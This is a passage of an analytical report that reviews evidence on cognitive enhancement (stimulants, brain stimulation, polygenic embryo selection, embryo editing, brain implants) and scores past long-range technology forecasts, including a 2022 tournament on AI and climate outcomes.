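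Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall and by 0.43 on tests of recall. Modafinil improved overall performance by 0.12, and dextroamphetamine had no reliable effect. An improvement of 0.21 would move an average person to about the 58th percentile. Most of the studies measured the effect of a single dose on a short laboratory test, so they are weak evidence about a year of use in a real job.

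Modafinil is more useful to tired people than to rested ones. Bostrom and Sandberg cite studies in which it improved attention and memory in doctors and pilots who had missed sleep. Over 24 hours without proper sleep, stimulants maintained performance better than naps, but over 48 hours naps worked better. A drug that helps a tired surgeon perform close to her normal level is valuable, but it does not raise that level.

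A 2023 trial by Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues in Melbourne tested whether stimulants help with harder problems. Forty healthy adults each took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in separate sessions, and neither they nor the staff knew which was which. The participants then chose items to put in a bag with a weight limit, trying to make the total value as high as possible. This task is simple to explain but quickly becomes difficult as items are added, because the number of possible combinations grows so fast.

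On the drugs, people spent longer on each problem and moved more items in and out of the bag, but each move improved the result by less. Their final bags were worth less than on the placebo, although their chance of finding the best combination did not fall significantly. Many who had done better than average on the placebo did worse than average on a drug. The researchers attributed this to more random searching. The trial was small and used single doses, but it is a good reason not to treat greater effort as greater ability.

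An earlier trial with 39 chess players found a similar trade-off. Players on modafinil or methylphenidate thought longer about their moves and lost more games by running out of time. Over all games the drugs gave no clear advantage, and a benefit appeared only after the researchers adjusted for the extra time.

None of this points to a drug that would make a well-rested adult much more intelligent. The law also slows the search by requiring drugs to treat a disease. Bostrom and Sandberg observed that every drug on the market with some enhancing effect had begun as a treatment for a recognised condition, because companies struggled to win approval for drugs that only helped healthy people. New drugs usually spend most of a decade in human trials, so any strong enhancer that reaches ordinary users by 2036 is probably in trials already, most likely as a treatment for dementia or an attention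 disorder.

### Brain stimulation

Electrical stimulation through the scalp is cheap enough for people to try at home, and early claims about its benefits were large. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled the studies in which healthy adults received a single session of weak direct current. They found no reliable effect on any mental ability that more than one research group had tested.

Later experiments used repeated sessions and currents that alternate at the rhythm of a particular brain region. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2022) gave such stimulation, or a sham version, to 150 people aged 65 to 88 for 20 minutes a day on four days. Depending on the region and the rhythm, participants became better at recalling words from the start or the end of a list, and the improvement lasted at least a month. A 2025 study of 72 adults learning arithmetic found that stimulation at the front of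 the brain mainly helped people whose relevant brain regions were weakly connected.

These results are more encouraging than those of 2015, but they come from word lists and arithmetic exercises, and most of the benefit went to older people or weaker learners. Bostrom and Sandberg noticed the same pattern with drugs. If it holds, stimulation will narrow the differences between people more than it raises the best performance. Larger trials by independent groups could settle within a few years whether the effects are real.

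### Embryo selection

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos and must choose which to transfer first. A company can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence.

The expected benefit depends on the number of embryos and the accuracy of the score. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points. If a score explains a share *r*² of the variance in IQ, its predictions across the whole population have a variance of 15² × *r*². Embryos from the same couple draw on the same two sets of genes, so they differ less than strangers do and show only about half of that variance. The spread of predicted IQ among them, in points, is therefore the square root of that half, or 15 × √(*r*²/2). Multiplying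 by the average height of the best of *n* random draws gives:

expected gain = (expected maximum of *n* draws) × 15 × √(*r*²/2)

Among draws from a normal distribution, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of a hundred 2.51. Gains therefore rise quickly with the first few embryos and slowly after that.

In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points (1.54 × 7.5). They assumed that predicted IQ among a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which in the formula requires a score that explains half of the variance in IQ (15 × √0.25 = 7.5). No score was close to that accurate in 2014. Even so, they expected the effects of embryo selection alone to be "significant (but likely not drastic)" over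 50 years.

Five years later, Karavani and colleagues used the scores then available and estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019). The formula gives that figure for five embryos and a score that explains 4 per cent of the variance. With ten embryos, the same score would still give only 3.3 points, so nearly all of the difference from Shulman and Bostrom's result comes from the accuracy of the score.

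Karavani and colleagues also tested height scores in large families with grown children. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of 28 families. The families averaged about ten children, so picking a child at random would have found the tallest in about three. The scores were therefore informative, but a poor guide for any one couple. Scores for IQ are much less accurate than scores for height.

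Scores have improved since then, though the size of the improvement is in dispute. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) report in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* that scores can predict up to 11 per cent of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. Part of that accuracy is useless for choosing an embryo. A score may predict well because people with certain variants tend to grow up in richer or better-educated homes, and a couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home. Lin and colleagues found that these effects are largest for cognitive and educational traits.

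The American company Herasight makes the highest commercial claim. It screens embryos for health risks, height, longevity and IQ, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). Scott Alexander's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that the company estimates a gain of six IQ points with five embryos.

Herasight's researchers tested their score on 4,642 pairs of British siblings, which is the right way to test it. Among unrelated people, the score explained about 16 per cent of the variance on a reasoning test, and its effect was about an eighth weaker between siblings. But the reasoning test has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so a person's result varies from one sitting to the next. The researchers corrected for this noise to estimate how well the score predicts underlying ability, which raised its correlation between siblings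 from 0.36 to 0.46. The formula then gives 5.6 points for five embryos, close to the advertised six, compared with 4.4 without the correction.

Correcting for noise is standard practice, and it is reasonable here because parents care more about a child's ability than about one short test. But the estimate then also depends on the test's reliability. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical post on the blog The Infinitesimal, estimates that selection on IQ scores could add at most six points with ten embryos. Without the correction, Herasight's figure for ten embryos would be 5.8, so much of the gap between the company and this critic may come from it. Outsiders can't rebuild Herasight's score to check it because the company has kept part of its method secret.

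| Share of IQ variance the score explains | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (gives the 2019 estimate with five embryos) | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 11% (Lin and colleagues' upper figure, if it all held between siblings) | 4.1 | 5.4 | 8.8 |
| 21% (Herasight's score after correction) | 5.6 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| 50% (Shulman and Bostrom's assumption) | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Couples would gain less than the table implies, because not every embryo becomes a baby. Suppose each transferred embryo has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a birth, and the parents move to the next best embryo when one fails. With five embryos and Herasight's corrected score, the expected gain falls from 5.6 points to 3.8. It is lower still for many families of non-European descent, since the score's effect in African American and East Asian American children was about 60 to 65 per cent as large as in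 European Americans.

An average gain is also a poor guide to what one family can expect. Siblings' IQs typically correlate at about 0.5, which leaves a lot of variation that no score explains. Even with the full gain of 5.6 points, the chosen child would have roughly a 65 per cent chance of scoring higher than an unselected brother or sister, compared with 50 per cent for a random choice.

Professional societies have repeatedly warned that polygenic embryo screening isn't ready for clinical use, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a review of the literature. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, a study of breast cancer scores, reports that nobody has fully tested these scores in embryos or established their long-term effects on children's health.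 In *Want a tall, smart child?*, Polyakov (2026) argues that the benefits are likely to be minimal while the risks to patients and children are real. Direct proof of a gain in IQ won't be possible until the selected children are old enough to take reliable tests.

Larger gains require better scores or more embryos. In an essay for the forecasting site Metaculus, Beck discusses whether a genetic technique that raises IQ by 10 points will be on sale by 2050. With ten embryos, that gain requires a score explaining about 38 per cent of the variance in IQ. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern calculated an upper bound of nine points, assuming that common variants explain about a third of the variance. Recent whole-genome studies estimate that common and rare variants together explain 33 to 40 per cent, so a score good enough for a 10-point gain from ten embryos would have to capture nearly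 all of that share.

With Herasight's current score, it would take a little over 30 embryos to reach 10 points, far more than most couples have. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* therefore discusses in vitro gametogenesis, which would turn ordinary body cells into eggs or sperm. Researchers have bred mice from such eggs. In 2025 a team in Oregon put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and fertilised them, but fewer than one in ten developed for six days, and those had abnormal chromosomes. Each attempt also uses up a donated egg, so the method would help some infertile people but would not produce hundreds of embryos. Growing human eggs without using donated ones still requires a scientific advance.

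### Embryo editing

Selection is limited to the combinations of genes that a couple produces, whereas editing could in principle add variants that neither parent has. Bostrom and Sandberg described mice that learned and remembered better after researchers altered a single gene, but the change also made them more sensitive to some kinds of pain.

Human intelligence has no single gene of that kind. Suppose each well-chosen edit added 0.3 IQ points, a generous figure for a common variant. A gain of 10 points would take 34 edits, and if each had an independent 95 per cent chance of working cleanly, all 34 would work in only about 17 per cent of embryos. Researchers would also have to know which variants cause differences in intelligence. A polygenic score can predict well using a variant that has no effect itself but lies near one that does, and editing that variant would not raise intelligence.

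The only confirmed births from edited embryos were in China, where the biophysicist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had altered a gene in twin girls to protect them from HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none expressly permitted it.

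Britain forbids the practice by statute, and China made it a specific criminal offence in 2021. In the United States, Congress has used a clause in its annual spending laws since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications. None of the three countries had legalised the practice by 2026. The American ban could end most easily, because it would lapse if Congress left the clause out of one year's law.

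In 2025 Preventive, an American company, announced about $30 million in funding to study whether embryos could be edited safely to prevent inherited disease. That year several international societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on using edited embryos to create children. Correcting one faulty gene is much easier than making dozens of small improvements, so editing against disease would probably come before cognitive enhancement and give planners some warning.

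### Brain implants and the 2020 forecast

Enough time has passed to check the workshop forecast that Nordmann criticised. It gave 2020 as a date by which paralysed people might communicate through a brain link at nearly the speed of speech, or about 6,000 bits a minute.

The phrase "a similar rate of progress" doesn't explain why the forecast has data rates reaching the speed of speech in 2020. A straight line through its figures for 2002 and 2006 reaches only 173 bits a minute by 2020 (2 + 18 × 9.5), or about four words a minute. An exponential curve through the same figures reaches the speed of speech 10.7 years after 2002 (4 × ln 3000 / ln 20), between 2012 and 2013. To reach it in 2020, the rate would have had to grow by 43 per cent a year after 2006, although it had been more than doubling annually until then.

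The table converts the main results since then to the same units. All come from people with paralysis who had electrodes in or on the brain.

| Year | What the patient did | Words a minute | Bits a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Spelled through the link | 1 | 40 |
| 2017 | Moved a cursor over a keyboard | 8 | about 310 |
| 2021 | Imagined writing by hand | 18 | 720 |
| 2023 | Tried to speak (two separate patients) | 62 and 78 | 2,480 and 3,120 |
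| 2024 | Tried to speak, with far fewer errors | 32 | 1,280 |

In 2020 the record for free typing with an implant was the 2017 result. It was nearly twice what a straight-line projection gave for 2020, but only about a twentieth of the speed of speech. The 2023 systems reached about half the speed of speech and got roughly one word in four wrong. The 2024 system, at the University of California, Davis, was slower but got 97.5 per cent of words right. Speed grew by about 29 per cent a year from 2006 to the faster 2023 result. The forecast was therefore much too early, but a straight-line projection would have been much too pessimistic.

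Much of the progress came from changing what the implant reads. Researchers moved from brain signals for cursor movements to those for handwriting, and then to those that control the mouth and throat. They also used language software to guess likely words. A forecast based on the trend in cursor typing would have missed these changes. The numbers overstate how much information comes from the brain, since the software supplies part of each sentence.

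Nordmann's other objection was that faster spelling doesn't lead to a machine that reads thoughts. In 2025 researchers at Stanford decoded sentences that paralysed people only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy. This brings the technology closer to private thought than Nordmann expected, and it raises a question about privacy. But the implant picked up words the person was silently forming, not beliefs or meanings, so the core of his objection still holds.

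### From patients to healthy people

For a person who can't speak, 32 words a minute is a great improvement, but a healthy person already speaks at 150 without surgery. Bostrom and Sandberg wrote in 2009 that people without disabilities could get most of an implant's functions more cheaply and safely by using their eyes, fingers or voice. By early 2026, about 20 people had joined trials of the implant made by Neuralink, Elon Musk's company. It has 1,024 electrodes, compared with the 300 or so that Bostrom and Sandberg called state of the art, but the trials aimed to restore lost abilities in patients.

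In IEEE Spectrum's *The Ethics of Using Brain Implants to Upgrade Yourself*, Sandberg said that an implant for the general public would have to offer something people really want and can't get any other way. If it only supplied information, it would have to be much better than a phone. He also thought reading signals out of the brain was much easier than writing them in, but that most of the important uses would need both. Every result in the table above comes from reading signals out.

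A memory implant has to write signals into the brain, and there is much less evidence that this can be done. In 2018 a team led by Robert Hampson recorded activity in the hippocampus, a brain region essential for memory, in a small group of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. The team identified the patterns of activity that came before each patient's correct answers, then stimulated the region with those patterns. Performance on picture-memory tests improved by about 35 per cent. Another team, led by Youssef Ezzyat, stimulated a different region in 25 patients whenever the brain seemed unlikely to store a word, and recall improved by about 15 per cent.

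These experiments begin to show what signal a memory implant should send. But they were short, and epilepsy often damages memory, so part of the benefit may have been repair of that damage. A 35 per cent improvement on a picture test is also far short of doubling how much a healthy adult can memorise in a day. Nobody has run a trial in healthy people, and an ethics committee would find it hard to approve brain surgery on someone who doesn't need it.

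### What the sceptics get right

Scientific American's *Premature Freak-Outs about Techno-Enhancement* is more skeptical than Nordmann about what is feasible. It adopts the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries", meaning "problems that it would be nice to have". The psychiatrist Peter Kramer worried in 1993 that Prozac would make healthy people "better than well", but the drug proved no more effective than older antidepressants. In 1969 the brain researcher José Delgado expected implants to help eliminate war and crime. In 2003 an American presidential council asked whether someone who downloaded a physics textbook into the brain would really know physics, although nobody knew then or knows now how the brain encodes a textbook.

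Forecasts of dramatic enhancement have a poor record. Critics and enthusiasts both exaggerated what was coming, and the best recent stimulant trials support the sceptics. Brock also complains that such debates distract from present problems, but that objection is about how best to use attention.

The sceptics' argument is weakest on genetics. Scientific American called genetic enhancement of intelligence entirely hypothetical and said that nobody had definitively linked specific genes to cognitive traits. By then researchers had found hundreds of places in the genome with small, repeatable links to cognitive ability. The effects are far too small to justify talk of superintelligent children, but parents can now pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted IQ, a development that a regulator waiting for dramatic enhancement would have missed.

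Small gains can also matter when many people receive them. Bostrom and Sandberg cite an estimate that one extra IQ point is associated with 2.1 per cent more income for men and 3.6 per cent more for women. Some of that association probably reflects family background, so the effect of raising a child's IQ would be smaller, but not necessarily zero. A product can also cause harm even if it doesn't work. A couple may discard healthy embryos because of a worthless score, or a student may become dependent on a stimulant that lowers the quality of her work.

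### Different planning horizons

The evidence supports different horizons for different capabilities, including different versions of the same method.

| Capability | Position in 2026 | Horizon for planning |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulants and scalp stimulation with small effects | In use | Within a decade |
| Embryo selection with gains of up to about six points | On sale, gains disputed | Within a decade |
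| Embryo selection with gains of 10 points or more | Needs nearly perfect scores or many more embryos | Several decades |
| Embryo editing to prevent inherited disease | Laboratory research; widely illegal | Several decades |
| Implants that healthy people would choose for communication | Trials in patients only | Several decades |
| Embryo editing to raise intelligence | Causal variants mostly unknown | Not enough evidence to say |
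| Implants that greatly improve a healthy memory | Short studies in epilepsy patients | Not enough evidence to say |
| A drug that greatly raises general ability | No convincing candidate | Not enough evidence to say |

The first two rows need little forecasting because the products already exist, but it is uncertain how well they work and how many people will use them. Any date for the bottom three rows would be a guess, since nobody can list the remaining steps. Those technologies could still arrive, and a large trial in healthy people or a well-tested map of causal genes would be a reason to make a first estimate.

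How far ahead a ministry should plan for embryo selection also depends on what it is worried about. Rules on advertising and score accuracy affect couples choosing embryos this year. Labour-market effects would come much later, because a child conceived in 2027 will start work in the 2040s. They would also be small at first. About one American birth in 40 follows IVF, so even if all those couples gained 5.6 points, the average for all children born that year would rise by only 0.14 of a point.

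## How accurate forecasts made decades ahead have been

Nobody can yet score a forecast of advanced AI by 2040 or of a memory implant by 2050, but the target years of many older technology forecasts have passed. If someone can score those forecasts fairly, the record may show how much planners should trust new ones.

### What a scorer needs

The usual measure for a probability forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 80 per cent to an event that happened scores 0.04, while someone who gave it 30 per cent scores 0.49. A person who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. With enough forecasts, the scorer can also check calibration, or whether events that a forecaster called 80 per cent likely happened about 80 per cent of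 the time.

Few old long-range forecasts contain enough information for anyone to judge their accuracy. In a review for Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) could not find a large, varied collection of forecasts made ten or more years ahead that had no serious problems.

Many of the forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast is. Another was that there would be "wide access" to a central store of data between 1971 and 1991. The internet fulfilled that forecast in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check against the measured level of about 370.

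A precise forecast can also be hard to check. One forecast from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers later found two sources for the true figure, but they gave different numbers, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were. Someone whose predictions came true half the time judged the odds well if they gave each an even chance, but was overconfident if they were 90 per cent sure. A success rate also depends on how hard the questions were, since anyone can score well with easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. A scorer therefore needs a baseline, such as a poll of educated people from the time of the forecast or an extrapolation of the existing trend. Muehlhauser found that such baselines seldom exist, and that forecasters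 often had little reason to try hard because nobody planned to check their answers.

Without systematic scoring, people defend long-range forecasting by listing predictions that look prescient, or dismiss it by listing embarrassing failures. In 1964 the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov predicted what the world would be like in 2014. The press praised his accuracy when that year came, but Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, knew of nobody who had measured it.

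### The hundred forecasts in "The Year 2000"

In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true down to "What were they thinking?" *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 per cent of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that their average rating was in the top two grades. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

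Albright (2002) found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, but fewer than about half were in every other field. He attributed the difference to trends already visible in 1967, when computing and communication equipment was steadily becoming cheaper and more capable.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates", which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive. He supports this reading with the book's second list of "less likely" innovations, to which they gave chances of about 17 to 83 per cent. This implies that they gave the innovations on the first list chances above 83 per cent. He also considers a milder reading, in which they gave each innovation on the first list a chance of between 65 and 90 per cent.

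The forecasters were overconfident whether they gave each innovation a 92.5 per cent chance or only 65 per cent. If 45 arrived, their Brier score was 0.47 in the first case and 0.29 in the second. Answering 50 per cent to everything would have scored better, at 0.25. The list could still have value, because people at the time might have found those 45 innovations hard to foresee. Nobody polled other experts in 1967, so we can't tell.

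### Counting hits within a window

A looser test is whether the event happened near the predicted date. Fye and colleagues (2013) applied this test to about 300 technology forecasts. They counted a forecast as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the target year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

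Fye and colleagues found that about 38 or 39 per cent of the forecasts they examined for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those for eleven years or more. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, a philosophical article on whether anyone can predict the far future, quotes their conclusion that long-term forecasts had "a worse success rate than a random guess". Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

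Open Philanthropy then commissioned a larger study of only long-range forecasts, using the same rule. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) examined 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, covering the economy, population and natural resources as well as technology. Her team could establish what had happened for only 435. Of those, 152 (35 per cent) succeeded. The success rate for technology forecasts was 37 per cent, more than twice the earlier study's long-range rate.

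The success rate barely changed with how far ahead the forecasts were made. It was 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 years, and 36 per cent beyond that. The rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one, so longer forecasts can have much larger errors and still succeed at the same rate.

Mullins concluded that every forecasting method did better than an uninformed guess, which she estimated would succeed 21 per cent of the time. Her test does not support this for every method, because she assumed that each was at least as good as guessing and looked for evidence that it was not. Forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded only 17 per cent of the time. She had too few of them to show that they were worse than guessing, but that is not evidence that they were better. The methods with larger samples and success rates of 31 per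 cent or more did do better than her benchmark. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, was not convinced by the benchmark itself.

Her comparison of methods has a similar weakness. Before she removed outliers, forecasts that extrapolated numerical trends succeeded in 48 per cent of cases and those based on expert opinion in 16 per cent. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, so they may have failed more often because that report was poor or covered harder questions.

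She also found that events were as likely to come earlier than predicted as later. But only 236 of the 423 forecasts in that analysis had come true by then, and the average timing error leaves out events that haven't happened. If someone in 1964 predicted a technology for 1990 and it still did not exist in 2018, the forecast was too early or simply wrong, but it doesn't affect the average. Leaving out such forecasts can make experts look more cautious than they were. In the RAND report, the events that happened came about six years sooner than the experts expected, but about two-thirds of the events had not happened.

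### Soldiers and science-fiction writers

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory reached a much more encouraging result. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they put the accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition. They collected 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five works published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists rated the statements independently, giving partial credit if a technology did some of what the forecaster had described. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use.

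This rule is reasonable for an army that wants to know what weapons could exist, because whether anyone buys them depends partly on politics. But it is generous to forecasters. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to judge, and they turned cautious sentences, such as one saying that a technology might be possible if research went well, into plain predictions that it would be available. They also had no baseline for comparison. One of their sample statements is that a tank munition will be laser-guided, but Soviet tanks were already firing laser-guided missiles in the 1980s.

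In 2022 Karnofsky discussed a different sample, several hundred predictions by the science-fiction writers Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein that researchers had scored. Excluding ambiguous cases, a little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's predictions had come true, and about a third of Heinlein's. Karnofsky thought this a respectable record. The researchers gave a fairer picture of Asimov than newspapers did in 2014, because they scored his failures too. However, the three writers rarely gave probabilities, and nobody knows how well an ordinary reader would have done.

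| Study | Forecasts scored | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 from one book | 33 | Average expert rating in the top two of five grades | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 on technology | Up to 10; 11 or more | Event within 30% of the forecast's length from the target year | 38–39%; 14% |
| Mullins | 435 in six fields | 10 or more | Same 30% rule, or within the forecaster's own range | 35% |
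| Kott and Perconti | 81 on ground warfare | About 20 to 30 | Working system in any developed country, with partial credit | 76% or better |
| Scoring discussed by Karnofsky | Several hundred by three writers | Mostly decades | Researchers' judgement | About a third to just under half |

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The average of the last column, about 40 per cent, is meaningless as a success rate for long-range forecasts because each study counted different things as correct. Kott and Perconti ask only whether a weapon exists by its predicted date, so they count one that appeared 15 years early as a success, while Mullins counts it as a failure because the predicted date was too far off.

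The studies also chose their forecasts differently. Two studies of *The Year 2000* found different success rates because they used different samples and rules. Mullins counted 12 of 32 forecasts as successes, or 37.5 per cent, while Albright's panel accepted about 45 of 100. The 81 military statements came from a search for specific predictions about 2020, and vaguer ones might have done worse or been impossible to score.

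Forecasts differ most in difficulty. A former prediction-market trader, commenting on *How feasible is long range forecasting*, argued that the title's question has no general answer because everything depends on the subject. Albright's results support him. A forecast that follows a steady trend in cost or capability resembles the 1967 computer forecasts, while one that needs an unknown mechanism is closer to the forecast of human hibernation. This comparison is more useful to a planner than any overall average.

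### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoids several of these problems. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts gave probabilities for 172 precisely worded questions, and the organisers paid them for accuracy and for persuading one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute published the results in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

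Four of the answers concerned AI. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to these outcomes.

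| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The widely quoted averages are therefore correct, but they cover only these four outcomes. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more.

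How bad this is depends on how closely the outcomes are linked. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures. But all four probably reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, so counting them as four separate failures is misleading. Even so, the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3 per cent.

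The same people overestimated progress in climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain why they underestimated progress in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

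Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the group's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat extending the trend.

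Forecasters showed a similar bias about AI in an earlier contest. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of benchmark scores with the results. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin in the first year and continued to do so in the second, by which time machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus made the best-calibrated forecasts.

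### What three years can show about 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions with their views on long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. The more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about AI, so accuracy so far doesn't help us choose between forecasts for 2050.

The lack of a link is partly to be expected. A forecast made in 2022 for 2050 covers 28 years, and the first results test only the first three. They also test a different skill. Someone can predict next year's benchmark score by extending the trend without knowing whether a high score leads to AI that can do a lawyer's job.

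A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noticed that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had also attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. The experts' better results on AI may therefore not hold for experts in general.

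The next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. If he does, that would be strong evidence for the experts' view, since they thought it nine times as likely. If he doesn't, that would be almost no evidence for the superforecasters' view, because they gave that outcome 99 per cent and the experts gave it 91.

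Before he pioneered the study of superforecasters, Philip Tetlock asked experts to forecast political and economic events up to 25 years ahead. He has said that their accuracy fell toward chance within five years. But Muehlhauser and *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* both point out that it remained above chance, so his data don't show that longer forecasts are useless.

The early results are a reason to be more suspicious of any 2022 forecast that relied on slow progress in AI benchmarks, but a planner can't use them to work out how many years to take off an estimate for 2050.

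### Correcting an arrival estimate

A planner can start by comparing the estimate with a simple trend. If the two dates are far apart, the forecaster should be able to explain why. The planner needs to choose the type of trend before seeing what date it gives, since linear and exponential trends through the same two figures for brain implants gave very different dates. This check isn't possible when there is nothing to measure, as with the signal that a memory implant should send, and the estimate then deserves less trust.

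Early milestones can test a long-range forecast while the result is still useful. The forecaster writes down what should happen within two, five and ten years, with a probability for each prediction, and someone else scores them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has done something similar in public. On 1 January 2018 he made dated predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel, running to 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019), he began grading them every year without editing the originals.

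A milestone helps a planner choose between rival forecasts only if they give it different probabilities. Suppose a planner finds a fast forecast and a slow one equally credible. If the fast one gives a milestone an 80 per cent chance and the slow one gives it 20 per cent, reaching it makes the fast forecast four times as credible as the slow one. If both give it 60 per cent, reaching it leaves them equally credible. This was a problem in the tournament, where the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed in their forecasts of 45 shorter-run indicators.

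Past forecasts give no reason to move every date later, even though failed predictions are easier to remember than missed developments. Forecasters in 2022 expected AI advances too late and green hydrogen too early. A planner should adjust a date only when similar forecasts of the same kind of technology have tended to be too early or too late, and should keep the adjustment small if there are few such forecasts.

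Overconfidence is a better-supported reason to correct a forecast, and the remedy is to widen the range. Suppose, with invented figures, that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives a technology a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 7 years, 50 per cent within 14 and 90 per cent within 28. The forecaster is then 80 per cent confident that the technology will take between 7 and 28 years, which is half to twice the median wait. But only 60 per cent of the forecaster's past 80 per cent ranges contained the true answer.

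On a bell curve, the middle 80 per cent lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre and the middle 60 per cent within 0.84. The forecaster's real uncertainty is therefore about 1.28/0.84, or 1.52, times as wide as they claimed. Because the range comes from dividing and multiplying the median wait by 2, the planner widens it by raising that 2 to the power of 1.52, which gives about 2.9. The new range runs from the median wait divided by 2.9 to the median wait times 2.9, or from about 5 years to about 40.

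The planner may also think there is a 15 per cent chance that the technology will never arrive, a possibility the original estimate ignored. The corrected curve then applies only if the technology does arrive, which has an 85 per cent chance. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent in the year the curve reaches 50/85, or about 59 per cent.

| Version | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
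| Original estimate | 2033 | 2040 | 2054 |
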